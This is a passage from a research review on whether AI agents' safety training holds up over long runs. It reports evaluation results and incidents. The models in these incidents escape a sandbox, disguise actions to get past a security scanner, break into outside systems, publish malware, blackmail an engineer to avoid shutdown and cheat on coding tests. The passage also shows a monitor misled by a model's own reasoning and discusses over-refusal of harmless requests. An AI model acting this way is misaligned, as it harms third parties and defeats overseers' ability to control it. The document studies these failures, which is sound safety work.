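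These dialogues are far too short to test very long contexts, but they suggest that practice with a sequence of decisions matters separately from practice with many tokens. Dang and colleagues found a comparable effect on capability. Their agents solved only two tasks on every one of eight attempts after training on the shortest openings of each run, and six after training on openings three times as long. Neither experiment compares short and long safety training in agents that act for hundreds of steps.

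### How much long data might be enough?

Developers may need only a modest amount of longer training material. *TurnWise* (2026) improved ordinary performance in multi-turn chat even when generated dialogues made up less than 5% of the preference data, and single-turn performance was mostly unaffected. Fine-tuning on the same kind of dialogues did lower some single-turn scores, perhaps because it copies the weaknesses of the model that generated the dialogues. Together with Meta's 0.1% figure, the preference-data result suggests that a small share of well-made examples can have a large effect, though neither finding concerns safety.

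Training on long examples needn't make a model worse in short exchanges either. In controlled experiments, *When Long Helps Short* (2025) found that fine-tuning on long examples generally improved performance on short tasks. *LongForge* (2026) compared its new long instruction data with seven other sets on nine short benchmarks. With the new data, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than with any other set, and Qwen3.5-4B scored within a point of its best result. Hu and colleagues' dialogue training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's single-turn safety score from 48% to 82%, compared with 74% for the best single-turn set.

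*SoLoPO* (2025) shows mathematically that preference training on long contexts can be split into two parts: ordinary preference training on short contexts, and a step that brings the rewards for short and long versions of a task closer together. For safety, a developer could take a request that the model already refuses, surround it with unrelated text, and train the model to give the refusal the same reward in both versions. People would need to check only the short version.

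This would work for the lock question, because no amount of unrelated text changes the right answer. It would be riskier for the billing run, where the right action at step 240 depends on what the user allowed at step 1. If the short version leaves out that permission, the training could teach the agent to ignore it. To avoid this, the developer would first have to find everything in the 400,000 tokens that bears on the decision, and having to read that much is also what makes long safety data expensive to produce.

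## What have long-running agents done that shorter tests missed?

Most controlled experiments on agents use runs of tens of steps, while companies now leave agents working for hours or days. The failures companies have reported from those runs are the most direct evidence of how agents behave over long runs, but also the least controlled.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it behaved in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

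In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's rules, under which entrants were to submit their work on a public website. Its sandbox, the closed-off environment it ran in, should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

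In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to obtain them. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. It explained its purpose both in its reasoning and in comments to the user. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the outcome.

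Before restoring access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model further and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory and can pause the session. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. In one, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

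By July 20, several weeks after limited access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It is hard to tell from this how much the model itself had improved, because the monitor could now interrupt it.

In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as one of two recent developments that underscored the risks.

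### What OpenAI learned about length

OpenAI concludes that an evaluation is most useful when its tasks and the length of its runs match real deployment. The contest case shows why. Suppose that a model searching for a way out of its sandbox has a constant chance of success per minute and needs an hour on average. A ten-minute test would then catch it in

1 − e^(−10/60) ≈ 15%

of attempts, and a four-hour test in 98%. The constant rate is an assumption and the hour comes from a single case, but a tester who stopped after ten minutes could easily have recorded a pass.

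OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. The model stayed aligned through longer runs after the company trained it to remember them better. This is a developer's own report of a failure of length generalization, and it fits what Shen and colleagues found when a long history separated GPT-5.5 from a user's rule.

OpenAI gives no figures for either finding, so readers can't tell at what length memory began to fail, how badly it failed, or how much longer the retrained model stayed aligned. The company made several other changes at about the same time, so outsiders can't check how much of the improvement came from memory training.

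The model may have lost track of the instruction to post only to Slack, but better memory wouldn't have prevented the other incident. The scanner had just blocked the model, and the model described its next step as a way around the scanner.

### Long conversations with people

A year earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged a similar weakness in ordinary chat. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, states that OpenAI's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. The statement gives no failure rates.

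OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) later reported improvements. The company built long conversations from realistic situations in which its models were especially likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. Because the cases were unusually hard, the failure rate in everyday use is probably lower.

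OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with requests that look harmless unless they are read with something the user said earlier. In long conversations with such requests, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These numbers are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If they are relative changes, a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

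OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user reacts to the model's answers over an extended conversation. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of all replies that comply with OpenAI's policies, so it can miss a decline during a conversation. A conversation with 100 replies scores 95% whether the five that break the policies are scattered throughout or all come at the end. OpenAI would have to report the score by position in the conversation to show whether safety weakens with length.

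### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' real systems. All four occurred during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

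Anthropic identifies two failings, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and a reckless model is willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model mostly maintained that the internet it was using was a simulation. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight.

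Neither failing is about run length itself, but the timing of the three incidents Anthropic has studied in depth shows where length could have mattered.

| Model | Actions in the run | When it turned to outside systems | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,881 | settled on its plan by about action 70 and carried it out around action 1,400 | reached the real internet at about action 30 |
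| Internal research model | about 1,330 | began breaking in at about action 770 | found at about action 486 that its target had shut down |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 2,070 | found and attacked a real company from about action 1,816 | had spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without success |

Mythos 5 made its decision in the first 4% of the run, so a test of 100 actions in the same environment could have caught the plan, though not the harm. The long run mainly gave the model time to get past the obstacles to publishing.

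Opus 4.7, in contrast, would have appeared safe in a test of 1,800 actions. The length of the run was a direct cause of the research model's problem, because the evaluation environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours and the model then looked for it elsewhere.

However, a late failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model's judgement had declined. Opus 4.7 might have attacked the same company at action 10 if it had found it then. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, and it questioned that assumption in only 1.5% of reruns of key moments. When Anthropic added a notice to the website's output saying that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which the model acted against the site fell from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. To find out whether the 1,800 failed actions mattered, someone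 would have to present a fresh copy of the model with the same discovery.

### Signs that the history mattered

The evidence of a change during the run is better for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident on its own to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such signs in only 1% of its actions. The comparison is uneven because only the fresh copies were asked a direct question.

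Anthropic therefore also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250, it did so in only about 15%, even though it kept finding evidence that the internet was real.

Context length doesn't explain this drop well. The harness compacted the history twice, which normally means replacing older text with a shorter summary. After the first compaction, at about action 870, the model almost stopped acknowledging real-world effects. After the second, at about action 1,690, the share acknowledging them rose to about 40%. If length were the main problem, both compactions should have helped. The different results probably have more to do with what each summary kept.

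Anthropic also tested reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It inserted this reminder near points where the model had taken harmful actions, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the next action.

| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
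| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns add very little to a run of this length, so the distance in tokens can't explain the decline. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action because it is already under way, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. If the turns after the reminder came from the original transcript, they also showed the model carrying on as if it had never read the reminder. This would resemble the inherited drift that Menon and colleagues observed. In an ordinary long run, hundreds of turns of the model's own activity follow an instruction given at the start.

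Momentum is a different problem from the poor memory that OpenAI described. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems were in scope, so the models had no such rule to forget. An explicit rule might have helped. In simulated exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out that access more explicitly. An agent would still have to remember such a rule and follow it many hours later.

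The research model's behaviour suggests that stopping early is also easier. Anthropic reran parts of its transcript with an added instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty. The model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. From a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. But timing wasn't the only difference, because by the later point the model had found other things to try.

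### Training as another explanation

The differences between Anthropic's models are too large for long runs alone to explain. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also treated something about the situation as fake, correctly this time, since the exercise was simulated.

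Anthropic found no single root cause, but considers one training decision a mistake. It had prepared early versions of training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without because employees found it much more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

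The experiment supports the idea that agents need practice at stopping when a task becomes impossible. It varied the kind of task but not its length, so it doesn't show whether that practice has to take place in long runs.

### How long are agent-safety tests?

Developers' and researchers' tests are much shorter than these incidents. Runs in BLINDSPOT averaged 14.7 turns, and the longest goal-drift runs by Arike and colleagues reached 64 steps. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, about 130 times the average number of turns in a BLINDSPOT run.

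Benchmarks that test how well a detector judges agent transcripts can also be short. Hong and colleagues describe the average trajectory in one of these, R-Judge, as moderate in length, and note that it requires less gathering of evidence over long spans than the other benchmarks they used. To test their detector on longer inputs, they rebuilt 200 cases from the LongSafety benchmark (Lu et al.) at eight lengths, the longest just over 8,000 words. That is about 11,000 tokens, less than 3% of the length of the billing run. The detector's small decline on this test is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on transcripts of several hundred thousand tokens.

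Anthropic's own tests lacked long runs, and they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The company is now adding impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs of thousands of turns to its evaluations.

Starting the test at the difficult moment takes fewer resources. One evaluation in OpenAI's system card starts each run just after the agent has met a restriction, such as an access error. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.

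OpenAI also reuses real histories by taking 54,218 past internal coding tasks, keeping each earlier conversation unchanged, and having the new model produce the final turn. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a service's secret key and used the key to read messages without asking. The billing agent faces a similar choice at step 240.

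This method tests how a model behaves late in a run without requiring a full run. However, the earlier turns came from other models, so it can't reveal problems that build up from the new model's own mistakes. A complete test would also include histories that the new model produced itself.

### What incidents can prove

One incident is enough to show that a model can pass its safety tests and still do serious harm in a long run, but not how often this happens. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as the four. But the search covered many kinds of evaluation and training run, so dividing four by 481 million doesn't give the failure rate of agents that work for a day with an accidental internet connection.

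The count may also be too low, because companies can report only the failures they notice, and failures that come with a convincing excuse are harder to find. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

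The main weakness of these reports as evidence about run length is that they lack a comparison group. They mostly compare older models in short tests with newer models in long runs. Newer models are also more capable, so they can get past barriers that stopped older ones. A fair comparison would test both generations against the same barrier in both short and long runs.

OpenAI provided a small part of that comparison when it remarked that earlier models gave up at the sandbox, which suggests that persistence was important. But persistence also makes runs longer, and an agent that keeps trying has more chances to commit a violation than one that stops at the first barrier. Long runs would then contain more violations even if an agent's judgement never got worse with length. Training may make agents more persistent, since Dang and colleagues found signs of excess persistence in agents that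 had imitated longer runs.

An experiment could separate the two by randomizing when the agent meets a restriction. If the same agent meets the same restriction at step 10 in some runs and at step 1,000 in others, differences between models can't explain a higher rate of violations in the later group. The testers would have to count every run, including those in which the agent gave up before it reached the restriction.

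## Does training a character hold up over length better than training refusals?

Developers who want agents to stay safe in long runs can use longer safety training examples or change what the short ones teach. Changing the content is cheaper, and the leading proposal is to train a character, with values and reasons, instead of a habit of refusing. There is good evidence that this helps models in unfamiliar situations, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether the advantage holds as runs get longer.

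The proposal rests on the hypotheses that refusal training teaches only a stock reply to requests like those in short prompts, and that a model with a character, or with reasons for its rules, can apply them whenever it recognizes the situation, whether at step 3 or step 300. Nobody makes a harmful request in the billing run, but a model that has learned to respect limits on its access could still leave the administrator's password alone if it notices that those limits cover the password.

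### Safety in the first few words

Training can make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its replies. The best-known evidence for this comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and it began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the version without safety training start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2%.

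Let h be a harmful answer to a request x, and h₁ the first token of that answer. Then

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can make the product tiny by lowering only the first factor. If the second factor stays high, a model that gets past the first token of a harmful answer will continue much as if it had no safety training. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model went on to give harmful content 42% of the time, and this rose to 57% when they supplied 40 tokens.

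This happens because safety training rarely includes replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. People don't write such examples, and a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces one during reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues therefore made 256 of them, with harmful openings of up to 100 tokens. After training on them, the model continued harmfully only 3% to 5% of the time.

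Depth here means position within one reply, and an agent starts a new reply at every step, so shallow safety doesn't predict that refusals will fade after 200 steps. But an agent's reply usually opens with a tool call or a remark about the task, where a stock refusal seldom fits. A refusal habit that works through the opening words may therefore have little effect on what the agent does.

Later work looked for the cause of shallow safety and better remedies. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to models' tendency to stay consistent with the text so far. That tendency might also contribute to the momentum Anthropic suspected in its incidents, though the paper concerns single replies. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognizing harm get stronger as a harmful reply goes on. These signs are clearest if an experimenter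 inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. In those cases the model seems to recognize the harm without acting on it.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used staged preference training to extend the effect of safety training further into the reply. Between tokens 20 and 100, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still acts early in the reply, but replaces the refusal phrase with an explicit assessment and then a decision on whether to help.

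*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* compared refusals in single exchanges and full agent runs, using AgentHarm's tasks. If refusals were tied to single exchanges, they should also become rarer in the full runs. Across eight models, the refusal rates differed by about 6 percentage points on average, with four models refusing more often in the full runs and four in the single exchange. The two tests also used different prompts and tools, but the results show no sign of a general collapse in refusals. As in the padding experiments, though, the requests were openly harmful.

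The evidence from conversations is less reassuring. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that a safer first reply predicted a safer conversation overall, but conversations ended with similar harmfulness scores whether or not the model had started with a firm refusal.

### Keeping the reasons and dropping the refusal

A typical refusal has two parts, a stock phrase and an explanation. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned small base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They varied only the safety replies, using both parts in one version, only the stock phrase in another, and only the explanation in a third.

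They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones with alarming words, such as asking how to blow up a balloon. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied.

| Safety replies in training | Harmless requests (XSTest) | Harmless requests (OKTest) | Harmful requests (AdvBench) | Harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase and explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
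| Phrase only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |

Without the stock phrase, the model answered far more harmless requests, but its safety was about the same on one harmful set and slightly worse on the other. Explanations that named the requested action worked better than generic ones, raising compliance on the harmless sets to 80% and 72%. Kim and Kim conclude that the phrase teaches models to react to surface wording.

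This could matter in long runs. A coding agent will read many messages about killing processes and dropping tables, and a model that reacts to alarming words may stop needlessly, yet miss the misuse of a password when no such words appear. But Kim and Kim capped their training examples at 2,048 tokens and tested short requests, so applying their findings to long runs is an inference.

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why stock refusals are weak. They found that models learn a fixed refusal much as they learn any fixed sentence. Models learned to reproduce both a refusal and an unrelated sentence almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. Replies that address the particular request don't all become the same string, and they are closer to what the model would already write.

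The team then trained the models further on ordinary data and measured the share of harmful replies before and after.

| Model | Safety replies in training | Harmful before further training | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | fixed refusals | 24% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B | replies fitted to the request | 11% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fixed refusals | 49% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | replies fitted to the request | 29% | 59% |

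Models trained on the fitted replies ended up safer, but most of that advantage was there from the start. The gap grew from 13 points to 16 for Mistral and shrank from 20 to 16 for Qwen. A comparison over length also has to separate how safe a model is at the start from how well its safety lasts.

### Anthropic's account of what went wrong with Claude 4

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, makes the fullest case for teaching reasons. It concerns agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent does something seriously unethical to protect itself or its goals. In the best-known test, the agent reads company emails, learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

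Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the capability training had produced it as a side effect, or the safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training data was nearly all chat and included no tool use. They hypothesise that a model in situations its safety training did not cover reverts to habits from pretraining. In this test, it would treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and act as AIs in such stories often do.

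Two observations support this. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour seemed partly tied to the Claude character, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Misalignment also fell during reinforcement learning, even in the baseline model, which is hard to explain if reinforcement learning was the source of the misalignment.

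The team next tried to fix the problem with different training data. They mainly measured the average rate of misaligned behaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Size | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Agents resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
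| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on 30 million tokens of demonstrations, in which every agent behaved well in situations very like the test, removed only a third of the misbehaviour. To get better replies, Kutasov and colleagues generated them with instructions about values added to the prompt, then removed those instructions before training. The agents in these examples explained why they wouldn't take the unethical option, instead of simply ignoring it.

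The advice data worked as well as a set of scenarios 28 times its size, although it looks much less like the test. In each example, a user describes a dilemma, such as whether to let automated defences for a power grid act without human approval, and Claude gives considered advice. The user, not the AI, faces the choice, and Claude uses no tools. Claude wrote the replies and revised each one against Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have.

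Without that revision, misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added data, so the advice format by itself did little. The revision plausibly helped by adding reasons, but it may also have improved the replies in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The training on scenarios also didn't reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment, a weakness the main tests didn't reveal. The model trained on advice did best overall on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

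### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that contained no demonstrations for an assistant to copy. It included invented articles and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and fiction about AIs that behave well. The largest improvement came from a big set with many positive stories, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 19% covers only blackmail, so it can't be compared directly with the 22% in the table.

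The documents taught the constitution's content better than the same information in chat form. Some of the stories narrated a character's thinking as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a hard conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these stories reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, though few were related to blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them with constitution documents, and put all four through reinforcement learning to see whether the gains would last. The advantage of the documents persisted. However, the reinforcement learning also aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

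Another experiment is relevant to the difference between short data and narrow data. The team took chat-based safety training, in which a user makes a harmful request, and added tool descriptions and more varied operator instructions. The user's message stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Models trained on the mix with these additions improved faster on the agent tests. The post's introduction calls the effect substantial, but its results section calls it small but significant, and the second description is the safer one to rely on. Since the tools and the operator's instructions changed together, the effect may not come from the tools.

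Even so, the training examples were still short conversations, and behaviour with tools improved. This fits the argument that varied short data can keep a model from learning some narrow rules.

### Explaining the rules before showing examples

Short examples can fit several rules equally well, and what a model learned earlier helps determine which one it adopts. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) makes use of this during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model reads documents that discuss its specification, including the reasons for each rule, before it sees any examples of good behaviour.

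In a toy experiment that shows the mechanism, researchers first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining a preference for certain cheeses. One copy's documents attributed the preference to affordability, and the other's to loyalty to America. Both copies were then trained on the same chats, which expressed that preference. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

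Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. They fine-tuned the models on simple conversations with one reply each. In the test, each model worked over a long context as a company's email agent, used tools, and discovered that the company might replace it. Misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. When the models were instead fine-tuned on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, the rates were 48% and 14%.

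This is among the clearest demonstrations that safety training on short exchanges can work in a longer setting with tools. But the test always had roughly the same form, so it can't show whether the benefit would shrink in a run ten times as long. With much more data, the comparison method also caught up on Qwen3-32B, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

Models also misused their rules less often when the specification gave reasons for them. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases when its specification contained only rules. Adding reasons reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules instead reduced it to 12%.

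### Characters in open models

Developers disclose little about how they train characters, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built a public method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a deeply caring one and a malicious one. A larger model answered prompts in character, and the researchers trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

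Their only test of persistence lasts two turns. The original model gives an ordinary reply, the user says "Tell me more", and the character-trained model answers. A classifier then tries to identify the character. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 after the full training and 0.79 when the training left out the reflections and conversations. The other two models improved similarly.

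The result is relevant because the model has to stay in character after a reply that doesn't fit that character. Agents face a harder version of this when they inherit a history of bad decisions, as in the experiments by Menon and colleagues. But one neutral reply is very little history, and the classifier detects a character's style, not whether its replies are safe. In one of the paper's examples, differently trained characters all decline to answer a question about buying steroids, each in its own style.

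In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents to be moderately cautious with money and other resources. Such an agent would take a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100, but would take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. They trained some models with a description of this character and practice on open-ended situations, and others with worked answers in the format of the main test.

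When the format changed, for instance by requiring the model to act through a tool, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on worked answers. On two Gemma models, training on worked answers did as well or better. One character-trained Gemma model also became too cautious and rejected every gamble that was only just worth accepting. So the advantage of character training depends on the model, even when only the format changes.

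*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly broad gains from training at OpenAI that rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

### A new situation is not a longer run

These experiments all test whether training carries over to new situations, formats or subjects. None compares character training with refusal training at several run lengths, and no other published study appears to do so. Character training could make an agent safer at every length without making its safe behaviour hold up better as runs get longer.

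Suppose an agent recognizes a risky situation with probability r, and acts safely with probability a once it has recognized it. Ignoring safe actions by luck, its chance of acting safely is

r × a

Suppose both kinds of training give an r of 0.95 in a short run, but a is 0.6 after refusal training and 0.95 after character training. The refusal-trained agent then acts safely 57% of the time, and the character-trained agent 90%. If 300 steps of work make an agent forget what the user allowed, r might fall to 0.5 for both, which would lower these rates to 30% and 48%. The character-trained agent would still be safer, but both rates would have fallen by the same proportion.

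The outcome would be different if a long run mainly weakened *a*, for instance because the agent tends to keep going until the task is done. A model with firm reasons might then resist better. OpenAI's report that its models forgot instructions in long runs concerns *r*. Anthropic's finding that a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns probably concerns *a*. Both effects may occur in the same run.

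A direct experiment would train two copies of one model on the same harmful and harmless prompts, one with refusals and the other with reasons. Each copy would then face the same choice at steps 3, 30 and 300, after a history it had generated itself. The testers would also need a version of each run in which the user permits the action, to identify agents that have only become more cautious in general.

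### When later training rewards the opposite

Agents also go through capability training, which may reward behaviour that conflicts with their character. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They used documents, examples and reinforcement learning to train the model on constitutions that included rules against causing harm and against cheating on evaluations.

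The new character failed to carry over to some agent tasks even before any conflicting training. It reduced cheating on single-turn writing tasks, but on software tasks where an agent can pass the tests only by cheating, the character-trained models cheated about as often as the original model. In a test of agentic misalignment, two of the three character-trained models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original. The agent tasks differ from the training conversations in subject and tool use as well as length, so we can't tell from these results which difference mattered.

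Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded cheating in coding environments with many turns. The character-trained models learned to cheat there too, though they still cheated about half as often as the original model on the single-turn writing tasks. Next, the team filled about a quarter of each training step with single-turn questions, including some about not gaming a metric, and rewarded answers that followed the constitution. This short practice at stating good principles didn't reduce cheating on the longer coding tasks. All the coding environments rewarded cheating, which is harsher than ordinary training.

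A separate experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests and the original model to 82%, but by the end the rates were about equal. The character did change how the models reasoned, because the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

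Giving reasons for the rules made little difference in these experiments, unlike in those of Li and colleagues. But the reasons were unusual. For example, one constitution justified the rule against harm by saying that America's lead in AI depends on trust. Each constitution also had only one full training run, on one fairly small model.

A small amount of conflicting data can make a model much less likely to follow principles it was trained on. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for choosing ships' crews fairly, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the most profitable choice agreed. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that put profit first, the model followed the charter only 13%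 of the time.

If something similar happens in agent training, a few long tasks that reward using a password the agent happens to find could outweigh a lot of text about respecting permissions. This is only a possibility, because the charter experiment used short, artificial examples.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the charter documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised the rate at which one model followed these rules from 19% to 53%, and another from 26% to 37%. Models might also follow a rule only some of the time if it matters only late in a long run and no example demonstrates it.

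Ordinary further training can also erode a trained character. In a single run, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) continued training two of the published models from Li and colleagues on harmless, unrelated data. Misalignment rose again in both, but less readily in the model trained on the specification documents. Khursheed and colleagues cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* as finding that some benefits of midtraining are lost in later capability training.

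### Drift and the difficulty of checking

A character can also drift within a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews findings of this drift, including one in Llama-2-70B after only eight rounds of talking to itself. It also discusses the argument that the "assistant" is a vaguely defined character, which models fill in from pretraining and many inconsistent training examples. If so, describing the character in more detail should leave less room for drift.

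*The Assistant Axis* found that Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, like Qwen, drifted little in coding conversations, which is mildly encouraging for coding agents. In "Persistent Personas?", prompted personas faded over about 100 rounds as the models fell back towards their trained behaviour. A trained character may therefore last longer than a prompted one.

Claude's attachment to its character is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. If a model acts less like Claude when it goes by another name, an operator who gives an agent a new name and role could weaken the effect of its training before the run begins.

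It is also harder to check a character than a refusal. It is easy to see whether a model declined a request, but a model can know a set of values without acting on them. In the charter experiment, one model mostly followed the charter and another mostly chose profit, but both discussed and endorsed it about equally in chat, so we couldn't have found the difference through interviews alone.

### Further failures in the summer of 2026

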